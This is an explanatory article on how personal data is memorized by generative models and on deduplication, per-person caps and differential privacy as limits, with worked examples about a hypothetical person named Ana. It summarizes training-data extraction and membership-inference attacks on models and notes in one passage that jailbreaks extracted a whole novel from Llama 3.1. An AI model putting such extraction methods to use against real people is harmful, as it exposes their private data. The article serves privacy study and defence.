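# Limiting how much any one person can shape what a generative model learns

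## How one person's data enters a model, and what it means to limit it

A generative model produces new text, images or speech after training on a large collection of examples. Developers assemble most of these collections from the public web, so the examples include staff pages, forum posts, photographs and messages by or about millions of people, many of whom never submitted anything. A trained model can sometimes reproduce a paragraph one of these people wrote, their phone number or a recognizable picture of their face. Researchers have developed several methods, applied before or during training, to limit how much any one person can affect the model. The methods differ considerably in what they restrict and in what anyone can prove about the result.

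### From a web page to a set of weights

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how personal data usually enters a model. Someone puts personal information on a website, an archiver crawls the site, a curator turns the archive into a dataset, and developers download the dataset and train on it. The information may be about someone other than the person who uploaded it, and its subject may not know it is online. The paper examines CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the software missed at least 100 million real faces and that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés.

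Ana, a hypothetical person, appears in 400 records of a text dataset. A record is one training example, either a sequence of text or, for an image model, a picture with its caption. Of Ana's records, 250 are copies of the same staff biography, each on a different site. Another 90 are posts she wrote, and the remaining 60 are messages in which other people mention her.

The model that trains on these records is, at bottom, a very long list of numbers called weights. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it did: minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really followed. A probability of 1% for the right token gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 90% gives 0.1. For each record the software computes a gradient, the direction in which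 a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and then moves the weights the other way. It does so in small random batches, as Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, explain. For a batch of B records, one step is

new weights = old weights − η × (average of the B gradients)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. All of Ana's influence passes through that average. Each of her records pulls the weights slightly towards predicting its own text, and one pass over the dataset contains 400 such pulls, 250 of them nearly identical. Image models commonly learn a different task, removing noise from a picture with the caption as a guide, but they too adjust their weights to reduce a loss.

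A model's weights cannot hold everything in its training data. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) describe training as lossy compression, which they studied using biographies of invented people. Their models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Progress then stalled for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The models began to attach particular facts to particular names only after this stall.

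Pretraining is the first, long training run over a broad dataset. Fine-tuning is a shorter run that continues from the pretrained weights on narrower material, such as questions with answers or a company's emails. A variant called LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of additional weights, called an adapter.

After training a model, a developer can publish the weights or keep them and offer access. Anyone who downloads published weights can run the model, inspect it and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the developer only offers access, users send prompts to its servers, and it can filter the outputs before returning them. Some developers also sell fine-tuning this way. The choice matters because memorization is different from extraction, as *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization,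 extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains. A model has memorized a piece of training data if its weights hold that piece in some form, and the piece is extracted when the model outputs it. An output filter prevents some extraction, but the weights still hold the memorized data.

### Text, facts and likenesses

The plainest way for a model to reproduce a person's data is recitation, as when a user types the opening of Ana's biography and the model continues it word for word. Long passages are easy to identify as recitation. Cooper puts the field's standard at 50 matching tokens, about 37 words, because a match that long is implausible as a coincidence.

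Contact details are much shorter and so much harder to judge. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of the Pythia models, which is open to inspection. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6% of them exactly. The rate was almost 20% for email addresses and about 3% for ordinary US phone numbers.

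Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, dispute that such counts prove memorization. An email address often contains its owner's name, which often appears just before it in the text, so a model can construct the address without having memorized it. They tested a different family of models in 32 languages and measured how much of each target the prompt already contained. In the largest model, the overlap averaged 90% for the email addresses it completed correctly and 50% for those it did not. For phone numbers, the figures were 85% and 18%. In many of the successful phone number completions, the prompt included a fax number or an extension that differed from the target by a digit or two. When they excluded prompts with high overlap, almost no successes remained.

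That would explain why Pythia did so much better on email addresses than on phone numbers. It does not show that all of Pythia's completions were guesses, since the models that Luo and colleagues tested had completed only about 1% of email addresses to begin with. A correct guess exposes Ana's address as much as a memorized one does. But the distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because no limit on Ana's records can remove a guess that never depended on them.

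A model can recite a text about a person without being able to link the person's name to the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of those people, and then tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, a model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answer only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model trained on five versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, answered 96.6% correctly.

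Their probes of the model's internal state suggest why. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the probes could barely detect the employer's name until the word just before it. The model had tied the employer to the preceding text rather than the person. With varied wording, it tied the facts to the person's name. By that logic, Ana's 250 identical biographies mainly help a model recite their text, while the 150 differently worded records in her posts and other people's messages do more to make facts about her available to anyone who asks. Other people's data also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose for the rest, whose single biographies had not changed.

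Researchers use the term "memorization" in different ways. Zucchet and colleagues call a stored link "knowledge" and use "memorization" only for exact sentences. In the broader sense used in privacy research, a model has memorized Ana's phone number if it has stored either the sentence containing it or the link from her name to the number.

A model can draw a recognizable person or style in a new picture without replicating any one training image. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, call this imitation and estimate that the Stable Diffusion models they studied begin to imitate after between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the kind of subject. Below that point, a name usually produces an invented face. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, prompted four image models with the names of 1,269 people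 with Wikipedia entries and found closer likenesses for the more famous (correlations of 0.36 to 0.53). They also devised a test that uses the consistency and distinctiveness of the faces to tell real names from similar made-up ones. For the least famous tenth, the test did about as well as chance.

A speech model may be able to copy a person's voice even if that voice was never in its training data. Some models can do this from a three-second recording, according to *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), and the user supplies that recording after training. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) therefore try to block chosen speakers while the model is running, including speakers who were never in its training set.

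### Three limits

Deduplication removes exact or near copies of records before training. A per-person cap limits each person to at most k records in the training set. Differential privacy (DP) changes the training procedure, usually by clipping the updates and adding noise, so that training would be almost as likely to produce the same model if one unit of data were absent.

A limit can work against one kind of reproduction and miss another. Perfect deduplication would cut Ana's records from 400 to 151 and remove much of the pressure on a model to recite her biography. But the remaining 151 all differ in wording, the condition under which Allen-Zhu and Li's models became good at answering questions. Deduplication would remove nothing from a set of 600 different photographs of one person, though a cap of 100 might keep a model from drawing that face. The same cap would let through a single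 message containing Ana's home address. None of these limits would prevent a model from reproducing a voice that the user supplies.

### What differential privacy guarantees

DP is the only one of the three that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit of data, and for every set S of possible results,

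Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr is the probability over the randomness in training, which comes from the random batches and the added noise. M(D) is the output of training on D. If the developer intends to publish the weights, M(D) must be the full set of weights, as Cyffers (2025) points out in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*. D′ is the same dataset with one unit added or removed, and the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. S can be any set of possible outputs. The number e is about 2.718, and the parameters ε and δ describe the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values meaning a stronger guarantee.

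Let S be the set of finished models that correctly complete the words "Ana's phone number is". Suppose that training without Ana's data produces such a model once in a million runs. With her data included and ε = 1, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million plus δ, since e¹ ≈ 2.7. With ε = 8, the multiplier is about 2,981, so the limit is about 0.3% plus δ.

δ has to be tiny because it is a flat addition. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes a procedure that picks one of n people's entries at random and publishes it in full. This always exposes somebody, yet it satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. A useful guarantee therefore needs a δ well below one divided by the number of units in the dataset.

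The standard way to interpret ε is to imagine an attacker who wants to know whether Ana was in the data at all. The attacker starts with some belief p that she was, examines the model and revises the belief. Leaving δ aside, a formula in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) limits the revised belief, for a difference of one unit, to

1 / (1 + e^(−ε) × (1 − p)/p)

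which gives these ceilings:

| Belief before seeing the model | Highest belief after, ε = 1 | Highest belief after, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 74.9% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who began with even odds that Ana was in the training data remains in doubt. At ε = 8, the guarantee does not rule out that an attacker who first thought her presence very unlikely could become nearly certain of it.

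The same limit also constrains the attacker's error rates. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) treats the attack as a statistical test, in which a false positive means concluding that someone was in the data when they were not. If the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1%, then at ε = 1 the test can detect at most 2.7% of the people who were in the data. At ε = 8 the maximum is 99.97%.

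These are worst-case limits, and known attacks may not reach them. Cyffers, who thinks people worry too much about the exact value of ε, gives the example of surveys that randomize their answers. Recording the true answer to a yes-or-no question 75% of the time requires an ε of about 1.1. Doing the same when people choose among 3,790 emoji requires 9.33, because each particular wrong answer is so rare. A large ε can therefore go with a modest risk when the secret is one of very many possibilities, such as Ana's ten-digit phone number. If a model trained without her data would produce the number once in ten billion tries, training with her data at ε = 8 could raise that to about three in ten million, plus δ. But ε = 8 does very little to guarantee that no one can tell whether she was in the data, because that question has only two possible answers.

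The definition compares two models, one trained with the person's data and one trained without it. It does not compare what an attacker knows before and after the model exists, and Kasiviswanathan and Smith show why no useful method could keep those the same. In their example, a study finds that smoking causes lung disease, and an insurer raises smokers' premiums. Alice, who smokes, pays more, but she would have paid more even if she had stayed out of the study, so DP does not protect her from that conclusion.

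DP also does not hide anything about Ana that a model would have learned without her data. If her employer forms every email address from first name and surname, a model trained on her colleagues' pages can guess hers. Luo and colleagues found that most apparent leaks were guesses of this kind. The unit of data determines how much of Ana's data D′ leaves out. If D′ lacks one record, it still contains 399 of hers. If it lacks everything she posted, it still contains the 250 biographies and the 60 messages.

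## How memorization grows with repetition

How much Ana's 400 records could reveal about her depends on how repetition affects what a model memorizes. Researchers have mostly studied the simplest case, exact copies, asking how many times a string must occur in the training data before a model can reproduce it. Their answers range from once to thousands of times, depending on the model, the prompt, the string and the test for memorization.

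### Testing what a model has stored

A researcher with access to the training data can give the model the first part of a training passage (the prefix) and compare the model's continuation with the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) held back the last 50 tokens of each passage. The model chose the most probable token at every step, and the passage counted as extractable only if all 50 tokens matched.

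Shorter matches produce more false positives because they can come from common phrases or from words already in the prompt. Cooper criticizes a study of copyrighted books that counted every run of five matching words and pooled the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt. For 24 of the study's 243 combinations of book and model, that method put the memorized share of the book at 20% to 51%, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

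Even a long match can occur without memorization, so researchers need to run the same test on a control, a model that could not have memorized the text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models on passages from their training data, the Pile, a public dataset of 825 gigabytes. They then gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which had trained on other web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

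A test that requires a 50-token match can't detect a memorized phone number, which is shorter than that. For short secrets, researchers can insert random strings, known as canaries, into the training data a chosen number of times. A model is unlikely to produce a random string by chance, so even a short match is good evidence of memorization.

A membership test tries only to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the record and classifies the record as a member if the loss is low. Easy text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so better versions subtract the loss of a reference model that was not trained on the record. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that the test scores a random member of the training data above a random non-member. Guessing gives 50%. Membership tests can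 succeed where extraction fails. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which a membership test scored 0.97 out of 1 while extraction recovered nothing.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

The first large demonstration of memorization used GPT-2. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 samples, ranked them by several scores that estimate whether a text was in the training data, and inspected 1,800 of the highest-ranked. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 contained memorized training text, including 16 with contact details of private individuals.

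One page in GPT-2's training data also provided a natural experiment, because it repeated some links to Reddit discussions many more times than others. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion weights, could output every link that occurred at least 33 times, but none of the three links the researchers reported as occurring 8 to 17 times. The smallest model, with about a twelfth as many weights, output only the link that occurred 359 times, and only when the researchers supplied part of its address.

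The figure of 33 understates how often GPT-2 trained on each link, because training made about 12 passes over the data. The 33 occurrences therefore amount to roughly 400 exposures. Counting pages instead of occurrences would have been even more misleading. The researchers extracted a random 87-character string that appeared ten times on a single page. If one of Ana's forum threads repeats her phone number under every post, a count of pages would miss most of the repetition.

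By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had measured memorization across a whole dataset, the Pile. A random sample would contain few heavily copied passages, so they drew 1,000 passages for each band of repetition, from 2 copies to about 900, at each of ten passage lengths. The four GPT-Neo models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies. Above that, extraction rose log-linearly, with each doubling of the copies adding roughly the same number of percentage points. Model size and prompt length had the same kind of effect. Ten times as many weights added 19 percentage points, and the largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

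Those percentages come from a sample deliberately full of duplicates. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that the 6-billion-weight model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 could not, which is still a lot of text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that a billion tokens of output from the same model contained 591,475 distinct 50-token sequences from its training data.

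Memorization depends on more than the number of copies. T5, a family of models that learns by filling gaps in a text, perfectly restored only 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size correctly continued 53.6% of them. T5 also did better on passages with 138 to 158 copies than on those with 159 to 196, because the passages in the first group were largely blank space and so easier to predict. GPT-Neo failed to reproduce some passages with thousands of copies, often because it got an unimportant character wrong, which an exact-match test counts as no memorization.

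### Photographs that came back out

Images can't be compared word by word, so a near-copy has to be defined by its distance from the original. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, measured that distance pixel by pixel. Their main target was Stable Diffusion, a model with 890 million weights trained on 160 million captioned images. They picked the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each caption. Different random starting points normally lead to different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another.

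From 175 million generated pictures, researchers recovered 94 training images using a strict distance measure, and raised the total to 109 after checking others by eye. Of the recovered images, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. But the researchers searched only among duplicated images, so this result cannot show that rarer images are safe.

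They therefore also tried unusual images, the ones least like their neighbours in the dataset. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 they tested. Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights, reproduced 3 out of 500, and all three had appeared only once in its training data. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes heavy duplication as apparently necessary for memorization, but not sufficient. The Imagen result contradicts the claim that it is necessary. Nasr and colleagues suggest that Imagen memorized more because it was larger and had trained for longer on a smaller dataset.

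In a further experiment, researchers trained small models on 25,000 small pictures each. A membership test that allowed 1% false positives identified about 70% of the training pictures, and the easiest to identify looked unlike anything else in the data. None of this work counts a new picture of a familiar face as memorization. For example, Stable Diffusion could produce a recognizable imitation of Barack Obama's face in a picture that was very different from every training photograph.

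### Recognizing a person's writing

So far each test has needed a record, or at least a copy of it to check against. In a user inference attack, the attacker wants to know whether a model trained on anything by a particular person, and has only other samples of that person's writing. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a GPT-Neo model with 125 million weights on the writing of some users and left out others. They set aside a tenth of each user's texts for the attacker. For m such texts, the attacker computes

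score = (1/m) × sum of log(p(x) / p_ref(x))

where p(x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to text x and p_ref(x) is the probability from the model before fine-tuning. A high score means that fine-tuning made this person's way of writing more predictable, even in texts the model never saw.

| Dataset | What counts as a user | Users | Median records per user | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
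| Reddit comments | A username | 5,194 | 144 | 56% |
| CC News articles | A web domain | 2,839 | 87 | 66% |
| Enron emails | A sender's address | 136 | 279 | 88% |

An attacker who needed to be sure would have had little success with the Enron data, even though the result looks alarming. When the attack could wrongly flag at most 5% of the people outside the data, it identified 28% of the senders in it, and with a 1% limit it identified 4%. The news result is also only indirect evidence about people, since each "user" there is a whole website.

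The differences between the datasets fit a bound that Kandpal and colleagues derived for idealized models that match their data perfectly. The average score is at most α × χ², where α is the user's share of the training data and χ² measures how far that user's writing differs from everyone else's. Enron's few senders each supplied a large share of the data, and their emails contained names and signatures. To test the effect of distinctiveness directly, the researchers inserted a repeated phrase into the records of selected users. A ten-token phrase raised the AUC on Reddit from 56% to 65%, so an email signature could make someone easier to detect.

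Among news sites with such a phrase, the AUC also rose with the number of articles in the data, from close to chance for sites with 5 to 77% for sites with 100. It barely changed with model size, at 65.8% for the small model and 65.3% for one with ten times as many weights. The attack did not depend on duplicates. The Reddit and Enron data contained none, and removing them from the news data lowered the AUC only from 65.7% to 59.1%. A person who has written a lot can therefore become detectable even if no text occurs twice.

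### Planted biographies

Studies of existing datasets cannot fully separate the effect of repetition from the effects of other traits that often accompany it. For example, a much-copied sentence may also be a simple one. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by planting texts in the training data and choosing at random how often each would appear: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. The planted texts included biographies of invented people, each with nine details such as a birthplace, an email address and a long random identifier.

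In the larger model trained on the smaller dataset, 16 copies were enough for an attacker who already had most of a biography to obtain the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy. An attacker with only the name did much worse. The models could therefore hold details about Ana that an attacker could retrieve with a few lines of her biography but not with her name alone.

The same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset. Timing also mattered. If the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them, and if they appeared only in the last quarter, it reproduced more than when they were spread throughout. This makes it hard to apply a threshold from one model to another. In Hubble, the model with 8 billion weights needed fewer copies than the one with 1 billion, so the threshold falls with model size and rises with dataset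 size.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the identical copies with paraphrases. The models could still supply the personal details, even when the prompts were worded unlike any of the planted texts. At high repetition, the larger model answered prompts that gave only a name more accurately after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. This result, from pretraining on ordinary web text, agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found in much smaller models.

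The researchers also planted conversations in which people revealed their interests under random usernames. The model barely beat chance at choosing the right description of a person from ten when given the username. When given the description, it picked the right username up to 34% of the time, for conversations with 64 copies. Whether a test finds a link between a person and a fact can therefore depend on which of the two the model is given.

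### How much a model can hold

A model's finite size sets a ceiling on all this. Morris and colleagues measured it by training small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. They defined the memorization of a text x as the number of bits that the model saves in encoding it, compared with a reference model that knows only the general patterns:

bits memorized = log₂(p(x) / p_ref(x)), or zero if that is negative

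If the reference model gives Ana's ten-digit phone number a probability of one in ten billion and the trained model gives it one in ten, the trained model has memorized about 30 bits of it. The total memorized across the whole dataset stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight. This figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to a different family of small models and obtained about 0.8 bits per weight.

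Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot have memorized most of its training text. In their experiments on a large dataset of real text from which they had carefully removed all duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Their formula also predicts that simple membership tests will fail for the average training record of a typical modern model.

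But a model does not divide its capacity evenly. Ten random digits contain 33 bits, which at this rate would fill about nine weights. A model with billions of weights has ample room for Ana's phone number, and whether it stores the number depends on how often and in what form the number appears.

The clearest evidence for production models concerns books. Cooper writes that chatbots tend not to reproduce training text in the standard tests, although jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, can still extract it. Cooper, Ahmed, Koyejo and Liang showed that some of these models have memorized very large amounts of copyrighted text. Cooper and other colleagues extracted the entire first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download. That novel is presumably among the most copied texts on the web, so the result is better evidence about Ana's 250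 biographies than about a message that mentions her once.

### Personal details that the task did not need

Fine-tuning also involves repetition, because the datasets are small and developers often go over them several times. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, ran membership tests after five passes over Wikipedia text. When they updated all the weights, the AUC was 60% for the smallest GPT-2 model and 99% for the largest, where 50% is chance level. With LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, it stayed near 50% for every GPT-2 model but reached 79% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Methods that train only a short set of inputs and leave the weights unchanged stayed near 50% throughout.

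In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ignore names they don't need for their task. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports to write each patient's follow-up plan. Names appeared in the input but never in the target text. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and checked how the model continued the text.

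Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights gave the correct name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after. Both totals cover only 15 different names, so the change is smaller than it seems. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, fine-tuning reduced the correct answers from 83 to 48. On a looser measure, which accepted any name anywhere in the reports, the original 1-billion-weight model scored 9,638 and the fine-tuned one scored 11,754. The reports were private, so the original model's matches were presumably guesses at common names.

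Szep and colleagues report that the frequency of a name explains less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. They calculated that figure with the looser measure, which mixes memorization with guessing, so it cannot refute the results on copied text. The names in the reports' headers better support their view. These names were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text, and its usefulness for the task, matters more than frequency.

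### One text copied, or many texts about one person

Ana's biography appears 250 times, which is close to the heaviest repetition in Hubble and well above the level at which the largest GPT-2 model could output every link. A model could plausibly recite it, though a much larger training set would make that less likely. Her other 150 records each appear once, and nearly all the evidence suggests that a model will rarely reproduce such records word for word. It can still happen, especially with records unlike the rest of the data, as when Imagen reproduced three photographs that each appeared only once in its training set.

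If 40 of those 150 records mention her employer in different words, the model has trained on that fact 40 times, with the kind of variety that made name-only prompts more successful in Hubble. But that advantage appeared only in the larger model and at high repetition. Each paraphrase also restated the same biography, whereas real posts and messages mostly say different things. If only one message contains an address, the other 149 records don't make the model more likely to memorize it.

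Her 90 posts carry a separate risk, since they share a style and perhaps a signature. If a developer fine-tuned a model on them, someone with a few of her other emails might tell that her writing was in the data, even if the model could not reproduce a sentence of it. The risk depends on how much of the dataset she wrote and how distinctive her writing is. Software that looks for copies would find none among these posts, and would not link them to the 60 messages in which other people mention her.

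## Deciding which records belong to one person

A developer who wants to keep at most ten of Ana's records, or to protect all of her data with differential privacy, must first decide which records are hers. In this step, attribution, the developer lists the people each record counts against. Removing copies of a record doesn't require attribution, because software can do it without knowing whom the record is about.

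Free text is harder to attribute to a person than rows in a bank's ledger, because it has no column of customer numbers. *PIMENTO* (2026), a proposal for searching private text safely, points out that information about one individual may be spread across many words, sentences and documents. Some existing systems avoid this problem by protecting one token at a time, but a token does not correspond to a person.

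### Privacy units and neighboring datasets

DP compares two datasets, D and D′, which researchers call neighboring. The difference between them is called the privacy unit. A value of ε means little until the developer states that unit.

| Privacy unit | What D′ leaves out | What D′ may still contain about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Record | One text sequence or captioned image | All her other records |
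| Document | Every sequence cut from one page, email or book | All her other documents |
| Account | Everything from one username or address | Posts from a second account, and other people's text about her |
| Author | Everything one person wrote, under any account | Her staff biography and the messages that mention her |
| Person | Every record by or about one person | Only what attribution missed |

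Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that most papers on generating text with DP do not discuss the unit, which they take to mean that the unit is a record. What counts as a record can also be ambiguous. If the training software splits each article into paragraphs and clips the update from each paragraph, the guarantee covers a paragraph. The guarantee also becomes easier to achieve, because splitting makes the dataset look larger. Results for paragraphs are therefore not comparable with results for whole articles, even at the same ε.

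Researchers also differ in whether they add or remove the unit, blank it out, or replace it with different data. Replacing a unit is like removing one and adding another, so Ponomareva and colleagues consider a guarantee against replacement about twice as strong at the same ε.

A record-level guarantee protects people unequally. In *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024), Chua, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on emails from the energy company Enron. Half of the senders had no more than two records in the training data, while one had 5,049. A guarantee for one record covers half of what a two-record sender wrote and almost none of what the most prolific sender wrote, so Chua and colleagues made each sender's address the unit. A second dataset, of book summaries, did not include the authors' names, so they used each book as the unit. Someone who wrote three books therefore counts as three units.

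Accounts only roughly correspond to people, since some people have several accounts and others share one. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that true person-level DP would need every record to carry a stable identifier for each real person involved, which is "essentially never the case in practice". For someone with several accounts, though, the guarantee weakens gradually. If each account has a guarantee of ε = 1, a person with two accounts has a guarantee of about ε = 2.

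### Secrets in other people's messages

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Brown, Lee and colleagues argue that people would still be exposed even if a developer knew exactly who wrote every message, because much of the private text about a person comes from others. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie the news. Deleting everything Alice wrote would leave Bob's question and his message to Charlie, and deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob would still leave the message to Charlie.

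They also found a real case in the Enron emails, where an employee sent a colleague his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. She did not work at Enron. If records are grouped by sender, the guarantee for that email covers her husband but not her.

Brown and colleagues accept that the mathematics of DP holds for any data, but they question what it guarantees a person. User-level DP protects someone about as well as withholding their own data would. That protects a search history well but does very little for a divorce that friends are discussing, because the friends' records remain in the data. They would prefer a guarantee whose unit is a secret, so that D′ would lack every mention of the divorce. But software would then have to identify where each secret begins and ends, and DP is useful largely because it does not require that judgment.

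Group privacy, which extends a guarantee to several units at once, offers a partial answer. Ponomareva and colleagues imagine a family whose members separately discuss one relative's illness. If five accounts mention the illness and each has a guarantee of ε = 1, the illness is covered at about ε = 5. The multiplier in the DP formula, e^ε, then rises from 2.7 to 148. That may still protect a long secret such as a phone number, but not the answer to a yes-or-no question about someone's health.

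The guarantee weakens with every additional writer, so it is no longer useful for larger groups. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before they published. Brown and colleagues point out that the journalists' messages were no less sensitive because so many people had written them. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for the public.

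### Counting an email against everyone on it

In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) propose a broader rule for data such as email, where each message counts against its sender and all its recipients. If A emails B to ask how he is recovering from surgery, the message belongs to B as much as to A.

A dataset of emails can be described as a hypergraph, which is a graph where a single line (a hyperedge) can join any number of points instead of exactly two. Each point is a person, and each hyperedge is an email that connects everyone on it. The developer chooses a subset in which no person is on more than k emails, then trains on that subset with enough noise to cover k records at once.

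When each record belongs to only one person, the developer can simply keep any k records per person. Shared records make the choices depend on one another. Keeping an email between A and B counts toward B's limit, which may exclude an email between B and C. A developer usually wants to keep as many emails as possible, but finding the largest permitted subset is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

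The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no line joining any two of them. It treats each point as a record and each line as a person, who is in the two records that the line joins. With k set to 1, two records can both stay only if no person is in both, meaning that no line joins their points. Any method that always found the largest permitted set of records would therefore also solve the graph problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The record problem is thus NP-hard too, even when each record involves at most three people.

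Ganesh and colleagues use a simple greedy method instead. It sorts the records by the number of people on them, fewest first, and goes through the list once. It keeps a record if everyone on it has fewer than k kept records so far. Their example has five emails among four people, with k = 2. The table shows the greedy method on this example, with ties taken in numerical order.

| Email | People | Decision | Emails kept so far for A, B, C, D |
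|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | Keep | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | B, D | Keep | 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| 4 | B, C | Drop, because B has two | 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| 5 | C, D | Keep | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C | Drop, because B has two | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

Three emails remain, the most any choice could keep, because B is on four of the five emails and can have only two. Taking the two-person emails in a different order would give a different subset of the same size, such as emails 1, 4 and 5, the subset Ganesh and colleagues show.

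Another test of the method used the abstracts of 1.9 million scientific papers, counting each abstract toward the cap of every one of the paper's authors. For small caps, the true optimum could be computed and compared with the method's result.

| Cap | Kept by the greedy method | Largest possible | Greedy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 370,019 | 374,663 | 98.8% |
| k = 3 | 475,831 | 482,128 | 98.7% |

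The greedy method loses very little compared with the best selection, though the exact solver did not finish for larger caps. The cap itself is severe, removing about four-fifths of the papers at k = 2.

The greedy selection is also skewed toward records with few people, because it takes those first. A model trained on the greedy subset did noticeably worse than one trained with the same amount of noise on a random subset of the same size. The random subset ignored the cap, so it served only as a comparison, but the result showed that papers with many authors made better training examples. Ganesh and colleagues also tried alternating between papers with few and many authors. This did not help on this dataset, because it kept fewer papers and so needed more noise.

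The greedy method handles records one at a time, which is too slow for very large datasets. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that handles everyone in parallel. In each round, the software lists as many records for each person as that person has places left, usually following one random order shared by everyone. It keeps a record only if the record is on the list of every person it involves. With the five emails in numerical order, the first round keeps emails 1 and 2, which fill the places of A and B, and the second keeps email 5. The result again has three emails, but this time they include the one with three people.

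Another shortcut is to divide the people into separate groups and train on one group at a time, which can reduce the noise that DP needs. But a record that involves people from two groups fits in neither and must be discarded. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) gives the example of a dataset with one record for every pair of people. With 100 people, it has 4,950 records, and dividing the people into two equal groups would discard 2,500 of them.

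### What stays the same when one person's emails change

Ganesh and colleagues offer a guarantee called fixed-graph DP. It treats two datasets as neighbors if they have the same people on the same emails and differ only in the text of emails involving one person, any or all of which may be completely different. A developer could tell B that even if every email he ever sent or received mentioned his surgery, the trained model would probably have come out much the same if all those emails had contained something else.

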